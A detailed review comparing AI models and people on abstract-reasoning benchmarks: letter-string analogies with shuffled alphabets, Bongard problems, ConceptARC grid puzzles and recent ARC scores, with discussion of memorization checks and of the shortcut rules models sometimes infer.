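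The second result comes from the Digit Matrices, where Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing cell from the bottom right corner to a random place in the grid. People's accuracy rose from 71.5 to 77.1 percent, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0 to 47.7 percent. This change requires no extra counting through a list, and GPT-4 could identify the blank's location in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference for people or GPT-4. GPT-4 was evidently sensitive to an unfamiliar layout, which the reply about counting does not explain.

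### Children, adults and three alphabets

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. Everyone solved five short puzzles in the Latin alphabet and then the equivalent puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of keyboard symbols. In the symbol list, for example, % follows @ and { follows $, so if \*@ changes to \*%, then ~$ changes to ~{. The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and the symbols were a secret code. These are the accuracies in percent:

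| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude-3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models matched or beat the children in the Latin alphabet, and all four did worse than the children on the symbols. The children were not especially good at the puzzles, but their accuracy did not depend on the alphabet. This makes them a better comparison than adults for studying transfer, because high scores cannot explain their consistency.

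Stevenson and colleagues also tested each rule on its own. All the models could repeat a symbol, which takes no knowledge of the alphabet's order, but they had trouble moving one symbol back or two forward. Claude-3.5 could name neighbouring symbols about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score fell from 68 to 46 percent. GPT-4 had shown the same gap between knowing the order and using it.

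Stevenson and colleagues limited each model's answer to ten tokens, which put the models at a disadvantage because they had no room to work through the list in writing, while the children and adults could take their time. The models did have the advantage of a worked example that the people did not receive. Every model gave some literal answers, such as turning gh into gcc because ab had become acc, while no child or adult did. The researchers scored these as errors, although they fit the example as well as the intended answers do. GPT-4o gave such answers to 13 percent of the puzzles and Gemma-2 to 21 percent.

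### What a letter is to a language model

A language model does not receive letters the way Copycat did. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be single characters, fragments or whole words, and the model receives a number for each token. A common run such as "abcd" can become one token, in which case the model receives no separate b or c. Webb and colleagues put spaces between the letters in their strings, which normally gives each letter its own token.

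Stevenson and colleagues showed people the Greek characters but gave the models the written names (alpha, beta and so on), because the models could recite the alphabet in that form. They also compared five ways of laying out a puzzle, though a person with pencil and paper would hardly notice the differences. The best layout, an ordinary question, averaged 74 percent over the four models, against 56 percent for the bracketed layout that had worked best for GPT-3. Brackets did particularly badly with the symbol list, probably because a bracket is itself a symbol.

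The order of the alphabet matters even more than the tokens. A language model has learned the ordinary order from its training text, so that order is in its weights before it sees the puzzle. The order of a shuffled alphabet is only in the prompt, so the model has to construct the links between neighbouring letters while solving the puzzle. A programmer could give Copycat a new alphabet by changing which letters its links join. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that the models they tested could not build a usable representation of a new alphabet on the spot. A survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), similarly interprets Lewis and Mitchell's results as failures of retrieval, abstraction and re-representation.

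Language models can find even the familiar alphabetical order harder to use backwards than forwards. Text almost always runs through the alphabet forwards, so a model trained to predict the next token has far more practice with "c, d" than with "d, c". *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small open models largely solved three-letter successor puzzles after two worked examples but still did much worse on predecessor puzzles. On the predecessor puzzles, one of them, a Gemma model, always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but produced the right new first letter only 23.6 percent of the time. In Copycat's network, by contrast, "successor" and "predecessor" are a matching pair.

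### Reasoning models in 2026

All the scores so far for shuffled alphabets come from models released by 2024. Newer models write out many intermediate steps before answering, which should help with both counting and looking things up. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that six models were right on a letter-counting test 80.3 percent of the time without such reasoning and 99.3 percent with a lot of it.

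Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave Webb and colleagues' shuffled puzzles to five current models in a study from November 2026. They describe settings for how much a model reasons but no tool for running code. Each model answered 600 puzzles with steps of one and 600 with steps of two. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Solver | Steps of one | Steps of two |
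|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |
| People in Webb and colleagues' study | not compared | 51.5 |

In early 2024, GPT-4 solved about 22 percent of these puzzles without code. GPT-5.4 now solves nearly all of them and is far more accurate than people on the two-step version, so it is no longer true that language models as a class fail when the alphabet changes. Even at low effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3 percent of the one-step puzzles. The other models vary widely, and slower models were not always more accurate. GLM-5.3 was both the slowest on the one-step puzzles, at about 64 seconds each, and the least accurate.

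Fixing a broken sequence was again the hardest category for several models. On these puzzles with steps of two, Kimi-K3 solved 48 percent, GLM-5.3 7 percent and Qwen3.8-27B 3 percent. Long and colleagues accept only the exact intended answer and do not report the wrong answers. Most of GPT-4's errors in this category had followed another valid rule, so Qwen's low score could mean that it cannot repair a sequence or that it infers a different rule from the example. GPT-5.4 gave the intended repair on 98 percent of the one-step puzzles, so at least one model can consistently find the intended rule there.

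Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet, which they took from Webb and colleagues, who had taken it from Hodel and West. That alphabet has been public since 2023, and the puzzles and the code that generates them are online. A model trained in 2025 or 2026 may therefore have seen them in training and could answer from memory, which a counterfactual task is meant to prevent. GPT-4 scored similarly on two alphabets in 2024, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for that model's results, but Long and colleagues did not run this check on the newer models and leave other alphabets to future work.

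## Bongard's original problems shown to vision-language models

A vision-language model can take Bongard's test almost as he designed it. It reads the twelve drawings itself, whereas people had to type in a list of shapes for RF4, and it answers with a rule in words. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024) gave all hundred problems to eight of these models, and the best, OpenAI's o1, stated the correct rule for 43. But o1 often failed to sort individual drawings by a rule it had stated, and for some problems it sorted the drawings perfectly by a rule it had not come up with. In February 2026, a system built around Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated the correct rule for 51 of 99 problems, slightly more than the average person in Wüst and colleagues' study.

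### Stating, choosing, applying and guessing

The main task is open-ended. The model receives one image of all twelve drawings, taken from Depeweg and colleagues' high-resolution copies. It is prompted to describe each drawing and then write a rule for each side that no drawing on the other side satisfies. Each model attempts every problem three times.

GPT-4o, one of the eight models tested, also graded the answers by comparing them with Bongard's solutions. Its verdicts on 696 answers agreed with those of two human experts 91 percent of the time. Under this method, a valid rule can be marked wrong if Bongard did not intend it. Wüst and colleagues accept this because Bongard chose his drawings to convey one particular rule. Depeweg and colleagues' solver relies on the same assumption.

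In an easier version, the model picks the rule from a list, either of all hundred solutions or of ten. Wüst and colleagues also tested two abilities that a solver seems to need. To test whether a model can apply a rule, they showed it one drawing at a time and asked which side's rule fits. A problem counts as solved only if the model sorts all twelve drawings correctly. To test whether it can think of the rule, they asked for twenty different guesses and counted the problem as solved if one of them was right. The table gives the number of problems, out of a hundred, that each model solved:

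| Model | States the rule | Picks it from 100 | Picks it from 10 | Sorts all twelve drawings by it | Has it among 20 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 | 24 | 72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 | 24 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 | 30 | 46 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 | 16 | 49 |
| Qwen2-VL | 14 | 11 | 66 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 | 22 | 42 |
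| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 32 |

Models do much better when they can pick the rule from a short list, as GPT-6-Sol did when Xu and colleagues tested it on the generated problems of Bongard-Forge100k. On Bongard's problem no. 85, which contrasts three lines with five, o1 never stated the rule but picked it from both lists on every attempt.

Choosing from the list of a hundred solutions is harder partly because some of Bongard's solutions are nearly the same, and the scoring accepts only one entry per problem. For no. 12, o1 stated the rule on all three attempts but never picked it from the list. That rule distinguishes figures with an elongated outer shape from figures with a compact one, and the list also contains the rule for no. 11, "elongated" against "compact". Nos. 36 and 37 have the same rule, so a model shown no. 37 that picked the entry for no. 36 would have been right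 but marked wrong.

The scores for twenty guesses are probably too generous. LLaVA-OneVision stated 7 rules correctly, but 32 appeared among its guesses. A list of twenty common contrasts, such as large and small or filled and outlined, will match some of Bongard's rules even if the model ignores the drawings. Twenty guesses also give the judge, GPT-4o, twenty chances to accept a wrong one. If it wrongly accepted 2 percent of bad rules and judged each guess separately, a list of twenty bad rules would have a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of passing.

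### Who the average person was

Wüst and colleagues recruited 30 people online, all with English as their first language, and kept the results of the 20 who finished and made a serious attempt. After seeing problem 1 as an example, participants worked through problems 2 to 100 in Bongard's order, in three sessions of about half an hour. The 20 solved an average of 47 of the 99 problems, and the best solved 68.

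People can do much better than this. Wüst and colleagues point out that five university students tested in a laboratory by Depeweg and colleagues solved 42 of 49 problems on average, and none solved fewer than 40. The online participants solved 20 of the first 49, according to the text of the online study, though its counts for individual problems add up to about 25. The students in the laboratory had to wait two minutes before they could skip a problem. The online participants had less than a minute per problem, and when they gave up on one, they did so after 49 seconds on average. Their average of 47 reflects quick, lightly paid work and is a poor measure of what a person can see in the drawings.

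Wüst and colleagues sorted the problems into five categories by the kind of rule. These are the percentages solved:

| Kind of rule | Average person | Five best people | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape or other concept | 54 | 69 | 77 |
| Size | 53 | 57 | 67 |
| Number | 36 | 57 | 42 |
| Same or different | 47 | 74 | 29 |
| Position and other spatial relations | 46 | 60 | 17 |

o1 did better than even the five best people on problems with rules about shapes, perhaps because it has the vocabulary. None of the twenty people gave an accepted answer to no. 4, which contrasts convex figures with dented ones, but o1 solved it on two of three attempts. It solved only about a third as many problems with spatial rules as the average person did. The total scores don't show these strengths and weaknesses. o1 failed 31 problems that more than half of the people solved, and it solved 16 that most of them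 failed.

### Rules that a model states but cannot apply

Anyone who can state a rule should be able to use it on a single drawing. For o1 the two abilities came apart in both directions. The published overlaps between the three tasks divide the hundred problems as follows, where "states" means on at least two of three attempts:

| States the rule | Sorts all twelve drawings | Has it among 20 guesses | Problems |
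|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 14 |
| yes | yes | no | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | 26 |
| yes | no | no | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | 6 |
| no | yes | no | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 26 |
| no | no | no | 22 |

In 28 problems o1 stated the rule but did not sort all twelve drawings by it. In No. 18, which contrasts figures that have a neck with figures that don't, the model stated the rule on all three attempts but sorted only six of the twelve drawings correctly, the number expected from random guessing. Wüst and colleagues suggest that models infer a likely rule from the whole set of drawings without checking it against each one.

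That may be right for no. 18, but the group is this large partly because the test is strict, requiring a model to sort all twelve drawings correctly. Across the hundred problems, o1 sorted an average of 77 percent of the drawings correctly, and in 15 problems it missed exactly one. Allowing one mistake would remove about six of the 28 cases.

Showing one drawing at a time also removes information that some rules need. In no. 2, "large" means large compared with the other boxes, as Depeweg and colleagues' program assumed. A person who saw one of those boxes alone might hesitate too. The same is true of no. 14, whose rule is about total line length. There, o1 again stated the rule every time but sorted only half of the drawings correctly.

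The wording of the questions may also have caused errors. A language model wrote them from two examples, each for a different problem. In no. 1, where the boxes on the left are blank, o1 got four of the twelve wrong. It could presumably see whether a box was empty, so the question or the answer format probably confused it. That does not excuse o1's errors on no. 18, where the necks are visible in each drawing. But all eight models scored between 39 and 61 percent there, so that question may have been badly worded too.

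Some of the failures appear to be perceptual. No. 16 contrasts spirals that turn in opposite directions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o called nearly all of them clockwise. In no. 55, a small circle sits beside a dent in a larger figure, and the solver must decide whether the circle is to the left or right of the dent as seen from inside the figure. The models tended to answer by the circle's position on the page instead. Wüst and colleagues describe simple spirals as a concept that may seem trivial to people, but only 5 of their 20 participants solved no. 16. They did not ask people to sort single drawings, so nobody knows how much better people would have done at that.

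### Rules that a model can apply but does not think of

On No. 8, the models failed in the opposite way. Every figure on the puzzle's left side is at the right of its box, and every figure on its right side is at the left of its box. Eighteen of the 20 people solved it. When asked about position, seven of the models sorted every drawing correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 94 percent of the time. Yet no model stated the rule on any attempt, and their answers were about curved lines, distorted shapes or symmetry instead. Even when the right answer was one of ten options, o1 picked it only once in three attempts.

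This is even stranger because the prompt for the twenty guesses includes a sample guess that contrasts figures in the bottom half of the box with figures in the upper half. None of the eight models went on to guess a rule about left and right. They could perceive a figure's position but did not treat it as a possible basis for a rule.

No. 37, with its triangle, circle and distracting squares, is similar. When asked whether the triangle or the circle was higher, o1 answered correctly for all twelve drawings, and the rule was among its twenty guesses. But in three attempts to solve the problem, it never gave that rule as its answer. People find no. 37 hard too. Four of the 20 people tested solved it, a rate close to that of Foundalis's students.

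Wüst and colleagues conclude that perception is a key obstacle. This fits the spirals, but not nos. 8 and 37, where the missing step is choosing which of many visible facts to compare. Hofstadter's 1979 design left that choice to focusing and filtering. Hodges, writing about the design in August 2026, doubts that one can say where pattern recognition ends and reasoning begins once a program has to do all of this. But the model's mistakes are easier to locate than Hodges's doubt suggests, because a direct question about one drawing removes the need to choose what to compare.

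### Letting the model test its guesses

If a model's guesses often include the correct rule, and the model can often apply that rule, then making it test its guesses should raise its score. The system in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* does this partly with programs. Its vision-language model proposes up to a dozen rules in ordinary language. For each rule, it writes five short programs that take a drawing and return "positive" or "negative".

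The model leaves some of the numbers in a program open and gives only a range for each. No. 11, elongated against compact figures, shows why. A program can measure how close a figure is to a circle, usually by multiplying its area *A* by 4π and dividing by the square of its perimeter *P*:

circularity = 4π*A* / *P*².

| Figure | Circularity |
|---|---|
| Circle | 1.00 |
| Square | 0.79 |
| Rectangle twice as long as it is wide | 0.70 |
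| Rectangle five times as long as it is wide | 0.44 |

The formula doesn't determine where "compact" ends. With a threshold of 0.8 the program would classify a square as elongated, and with 0.4 it would classify the longest rectangle as compact. If the first three figures should count as compact, any threshold between 0.44 and 0.70 works. A model is bad at guessing such a number but good at giving a range for it, here 0 to 1.

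The system finds the threshold with Bayesian optimization, a method for searching with few trials. In each of fifteen rounds, it tries a threshold, counts how many of ten drawings the program sorts correctly, and uses the results so far to choose the next threshold. It keeps a program that gets at least nine of the ten right, and it gives the model one chance to repair a program that falls short of a perfect score. The system holds out one drawing from each side as a check. If no program passes, the model sorts those two drawings directly by looking at them. The system then selects the rules that do best on these tests.

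On problem 11, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone answered that the left-hand figures had less rotational symmetry, and one of the two human raters rejected this answer. The full system answered that the left-hand figures were longer in one dimension than the other. Claude solved 44 of problems 2 to 100 alone and 51 as part of the full system. GPT-4o solved 24 alone and 31 as part of the full system.

The answers that Langenfeld and colleagues publish for each problem show more differences between Claude alone and the full system than the totals do. Counting no. 1, the full system solved 13 problems that Claude alone had failed, including nos. 2, 36 and 37, and failed six that Claude alone had solved, including nos. 6 and 19. For no. 6, which contrasts triangles with quadrilaterals, the full system added a needless condition about a corner pointing up or down. For no. 19, Claude alone had written that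 the main connecting part ran horizontally on one side and vertically on the other, which is Bongard's solution without the word "neck". The full system replaced this with a long description of balanced halves and horizontal segments, which only one rater accepted.

A fitted threshold can also make a bad rule look good. Suppose a program measures something irrelevant, so five left-hand and five right-hand drawings fall in random order along its scale. There are 252 possible orders, and in 10 of them some threshold puts at least nine drawings on the correct side. An irrelevant program therefore passes about 4 percent of the time, and the system may write 60 programs for one puzzle. Testing on the two drawings left out of the fitting catches some of these accidents but not all. For no. 56, where the objects in a box share a texture, the system answered that no shape appears at the bottom centre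 of the image. Maksimov would have called that a superstition, and this system has no safeguard like his requirement of separate clusters.

Programs helped most with spatial rules, where o1 had been weakest. When Langenfeld and colleagues gave Claude the correct rule and asked it to sort drawings, using programs instead of looking raised its accuracy from 74 to 79 percent on spatial problems but lowered it from 88 to 76 percent on number problems. They explain that in many number problems each drawing has to be divided into parts in its own way, which is hard to write as one procedure. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision Language Programs*, the model instead describes the pictures, and a search combines its descriptions into a rule, much as Depeweg and colleagues' program did with the output of hand-built detectors.

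Langenfeld and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier system had exceeded average human accuracy on the problems. But their system had advantages over the people it was compared with. When it proposes rules, half of its prompts include the correct solutions to the three preceding problems. The people also worked in Bongard's order, but nobody told them the answers. Langenfeld and colleagues had also prepared programs for 59 of the problems, some written by hand and others edited from earlier output, and the system shows the model the program that best matches the proposed rule. The system gets less help than RF4 did, since nobody describes the drawings for it, but people who knew the puzzles prepared it, as Foundalis did with Phaeaco.

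The choice of human comparison group matters more. The full system solved 33 of the 49 problems numbered 2 to 50, and the online participants averaged about 25. The five students in the laboratory solved 42 of what appear to be the same 49.

A rule counted only if both raters accepted it. If one acceptance had been enough, the full system's total, including no. 1, would have been 62 instead of 52, and Claude alone would have scored 54 instead of 45. The gap between them would have grown only from 7 to 8.

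### Could the models have remembered the answers?

The hundred problems have been in print since 1967, and Foundalis's website lists the solutions. Wüst and colleagues took their reference answers from that list and acknowledge that the problems may have been in the models' training data. A model that had memorized a solution could state it without seeing the feature it describes, which may explain o1's performance on problem 18.

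Langenfeld and colleagues tested for memorization by swapping the sides. They gave the models the correct rule and examples from both sides, and asked them to sort the remaining drawings, first with the left-hand drawings as the positive examples and then with the right-hand ones. Claude's accuracy went from 83.5 to 83.8 percent and GPT-4o's from 77.5 to 77.1.

This shows that the models do not rely on having memorized which drawing belongs to which side. It reveals little about whether they memorized the rule, the more likely kind of memorization, because the prompt contains the rule in both versions and recalling it would not help. Recall would help when the model has to state the rule, but Langenfeld and colleagues did not try the swap on that task. Even if they had, a model that remembered "triangles and quadrilaterals" could have reversed the pair.

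The pattern of failures is better evidence. No model in the first study solved no. 8, although its solution is short, easy to remember and on the same public list as the others. If o1 had known the list well, it should also have picked more than 57 of the hundred correct answers when given the whole list. Memory may have contributed a few correct answers, but if it had supplied most of them, it would also have supplied the easy ones that the models missed. A cleaner test would use new pictures that follow Bongard's rules.

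### The same rules in photographs

Researchers have made several collections of Bongard problems from photographs, which resemble a vision-language model's training data much more than Bongard's line drawings do. Bongard-OpenWorld, from 2024, has 1,010 problems with everyday content. In one, every picture on the left shows the top of a snow-covered mountain, and the pictures on the right do not. The best model tested in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav, 2025) was Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, which sorted new pictures with 93.6 percent accuracy, compared with 91.0 percent for people.

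A model can get most of that score without finding the rule. Vompa and colleagues took the numbers Qwen2.5-VL uses to represent each photograph, averaged them for each side, and assigned the new photograph to the side with the more similar average. This got 86.8 percent right. It amounts to dividing the pictures with a flat surface, the method Bongard wanted his puzzles to defeat. Snowy mountain tops resemble one another in a way that the boxes of no. 56 do not, so photographs of everyday things form the neat clusters he had avoided.

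The same comparison can distinguish poor perception from poor use of what a model perceives. Phi 3.5 Vision, a small Microsoft model, answered 59.0 percent of the questions correctly, while the averaging method applied to its own representations scored 84.0 percent, so its difficulty with these problems was in using what it perceived. Grouping the photographs by side in the prompt, without any training, raised its score to 79.4 percent. Training a few extra inputs placed at the end of the prompt, which cannot change how the model represents the photographs, raised it to 94.2 percent.

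Phi's shortfall was harder to fix on Bongard-HOI, a collection of about 53,000 problems on what people do with objects, such as jumping on a motorcycle. Phi scored 52.1 percent and the averaging method 71.9, and the extra inputs raised Phi's score only to 63.2. Vompa and colleagues had to adjust the model's weights to reach 78.6. They conclude that a prompt can bring out an existing ability to compare things, but that comparing relations takes deeper changes.

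Bongard-RWR keeps Bongard's own rules instead of replacing them with everyday ones, and illustrates 60 problems with photographs found by hand. The rule "vertical", for instance, might be shown by a tree, a building or a person standing up. *Bongard-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) enlarged the dataset with generated images. One model described each photograph, another wrote fifteen variations on each description, and an image generator made images from these. People then removed the images that missed the rule or showed something from the other side's rule.

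Pawlonka and colleagues put together ten left sides and ten right sides for each of 54 source problems, then paired every left side with every right side to get a hundred problems per source. The resulting 5,400 problems cover only 49 rules, and many share half of their pictures. A high score would be good evidence that a model can handle varied pictures, but it would not show that the model can handle many rules.

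The strongest of four openly available models, InternVL 2.5, picked the correct rule from two options 91 percent of the time and from sixteen options 57 percent of the time. LLaVA-Next and MiniCPM-o each scored 19 percent with sixteen options, where guessing would give about 6 percent. In Wüst and colleagues' study, InternVL 2.5 picked the correct rule from lists of ten for 60 of Bongard's hundred problems. The two results are hard to compare exactly because Bongard-RWR+ leaves out rules that photographs cannot show and the lists differ in length. But InternVL 2.5 did not do much worse on the previously unpublished pictures, as it should have if it had relied on remembering Bongard's drawings.

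### Newer models

AI companies have since replaced every model in these studies. *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, a 2026 article in Understanding AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image puzzles that had defeated the best models of the year before, but that their geometric reasoning is still at the level of young children. The problems with newly combined rules in Bongard-Forge100k, on which GPT-6-Sol scored 5 percent, are closer to Bongard's than these puzzles are.

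## ConceptARC, grid puzzles given as text and as images

Vaishnav and Tammet gave drawing commands to one group of models and images to another, so they could not separate the effect of the input from that of the model. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute gave each of three models the same coloured-grid puzzles both as rows of digits and as pictures. OpenAI's o3 solved 77 percent of the puzzles from the digits and 6 percent from the pictures. The group also asked the models for the rule behind each answer. Judging by those rules, o3 reasoned about the pictures much better than its 6 percent score suggests.

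### Chollet's grids

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of 1,000 puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. As in a Bongard problem, the solver has to find a rule from a few examples. Each example is a pair of grids, one before a change and one after it, and the solver makes the same change to a new grid. A grid has up to 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours. Each colour has a number from 0 to 9, so a tester can show a grid as a picture or print it as digits. In this invented example, 0 is black, 1 blue, 3 green and 4 yellow:

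```
Before          After
0 4 4 0         0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0
3 3 0 0         3 3 0 0
0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0
0 0 1 1         0 0 0 0
```

The rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only what psychologists call core knowledge, meaning ideas about objects, small numbers and simple geometry that people have from birth or learn very early.

### Ten puzzles for each concept

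A program that solves one ARC puzzle may have found a trick that works only there, but such a trick is unlikely to solve ten different puzzles on the same concept. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "count", with ten easy puzzles for each and three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, it keeps only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they aren't.

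Moskvichev and colleagues tested 415 people, GPT-4, and the two best programs from a 2020 competition on Chollet's puzzles. Those programs search for a chain of hand-written grid operations, such as rotating a grid, that turns each "before" into its "after". With three guesses per test grid, people averaged 91 percent over the 16 concepts, the two programs 51 and 28 percent, and GPT-4 19 percent. On Chollet's harder puzzles, the two programs had scored 21 and 19 percent, so the easier puzzles showed a larger difference between them. People's mistakes were often near misses. For example, one person copied an object to the right place but then deleted the original.

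Mitchell and two colleagues reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) that GPT-4V, the version that accepts images, did substantially worse than GPT-4, which received the grids as digits.

### The same puzzles as digits and as pictures

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) made the fuller comparison in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, first titled *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?* They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 480 test grids. Each model had one try to write the answer as a grid of digits and state the rule in words. In some runs it could also write and run Python code. The human figures come from the 2023 study, in which participants saw pictures and drew their answers. The human score of 73 percent is lower than the 91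 percent above because it counts only the first guess.

| Solver | Digits | Pictures | Digits, with Python | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| People | not tested | 73 | not tested | not tested |

One wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. A model that copies each cell correctly 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets an entire 10 by 10 grid right 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The models often got the number of rows and columns in a picture wrong. Python helped o3 because o3 could use image-processing code to read the cells from the picture, much as Depeweg and colleagues' routines did for Bongard's drawings.

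Answer format also affected Claude's score on digits without Python, which rises from 60.2 to 72.5 percent if correct grids in the wrong format are counted.

### A right grid from an unintended rule

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a single row of coloured cells, and the answer is one cell with the colour in the middle. Claude, working from the digits, gave a different rule. It looked for the digits that occur least often, put them in ascending order and took the second one, or the only one if there was just one. This rule fits all the examples and gives the right answer for the test row. The following rows are invented, and show where the two rules agree and where they differ:

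| Row | Middle cell | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 5 8 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 2 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 3 3 3 8 | 3 | 8 |

In the second row, the rules give the same answer only because of how the colours are numbered. The digits 2, 4 and 7 stand for red, yellow and orange. If yellow were 9, the row would read 2 9 7 and Claude's rule would pick orange, although yellow would still be in the middle. A person looking at the colours can't make this mistake, because colours have no ascending order.

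Gemini used the number code as a shortcut in a puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects. It sorted the objects by size, then by digit, and removed the first two, which this time gave a wrong grid. In the invented grid above, where all three bars have two cells, the same method would remove the blue and green bars and keep the yellow one.

Other shortcuts don't involve digits. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This often works, because the shapes on top hide some of the bottom shape's cells. But it fails, for example, when a plus sign of five cells lies on a 4 by 4 square. The plus fills 5 of the 9 cells in its rectangle (56 percent) and the visible part of the square fills 11 of 16 (69 percent), so the rule wrongly identifies the plus as the bottom shape.

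### How often the rule was the intended one

Beger and colleagues sorted the stated rules by hand into three classes: the intended rule, a shortcut that fits the examples, and a rule that doesn't fit them. In a check on 192 rules, pairs of judges agreed 85 percent of the time. The table covers only the cases where the grid was right, with Python available to the models, and gives percentages:

| Solver | Intended | Shortcut | Wrong | Not classifiable |
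|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| o3, pictures | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0 |
| People, pictures | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

Beger and colleagues conclude that people find the intended rule far more often than the models do, but the size of the gap depends on how the unclassifiable answers are counted. People's share is 91 percent if those answers are left out and 74 percent, about the same as o3's, if they all count as failures. The true figure is probably nearer 91, since an unclear sentence from somebody who drew the right grid is more likely to reflect careless writing than a shortcut.

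The comparison also lacks a control, since people saw colours and the models saw digits. Beger and colleagues concede that people given digits might have used some of the same shortcuts. They reply that they are disputing the inference from high scores on digits to humanlike abstraction, and their evidence against that inference is good.

Models sometimes stated the intended rule and still produced a wrong grid. Combining the figures for right and wrong grids gives the share of all 480 cases in which each model, with Python, found the intended rule:

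| Solver | Right grid, digits | Intended rule, digits | Right grid, pictures | Intended rule, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 | 57 | 29 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 57 | 7 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 46 | 6 | 24 |

When the puzzles were given as pictures instead of digits, o3's score fell by 46 points on grids but only 17 on rules. Its trouble with pictures was therefore mostly in reading and copying the grid rather than in finding the rule. Claude's share of intended rules fell by 43 points, nearly as much as its grid score, so pictures also made it worse at finding the rule.

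When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55 percent of cases, so a single answer does not establish a model's settled strategy.

### A hundred puzzles for each concept

Moskvichev and colleagues wrote their puzzles by hand because they doubted that a program could produce varied puzzles on a concept without having the concept itself. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) instead wrote layouts, ways of selecting objects and actions to perform on them, along with restrictions for each concept. A program then combined these parts into 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They checked the puzzles by hand and corrected the 6 percent that had faults.

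Mondorf and colleagues gave the grids as text to eight openly available language models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the test grids right, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. They take this as a sign that the models solve puzzles inconsistently. A solver that found the rule in 71 percent of puzzles and applied it correctly to 90 percent of those puzzles' grids would produce nearly the same two figures. So would a solver using shortcuts that work on only some grids. Telling the two apart would require stated rules like those Beger and colleagues collected.

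Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the numbers the models use internally to represent each puzzle. Puzzles with similar representations tended to share an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when they came from different concepts. Puzzles about "inside and outside" did not form their own group. The models seem to have general categories for these puzzles, but not the ones the designers had in mind.

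### Scores on ARC in late 2026

ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, has two successors. Most puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 (2025) combine several rules, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that maintains the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8 on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 on ARC-AGI-3 as of November 2026. It lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 98.5, 94.2 and 99.1 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5, 93.8 and 97.7. The foundation also runs a competition for systems that work offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December, compared with 24.03 percent the year before.

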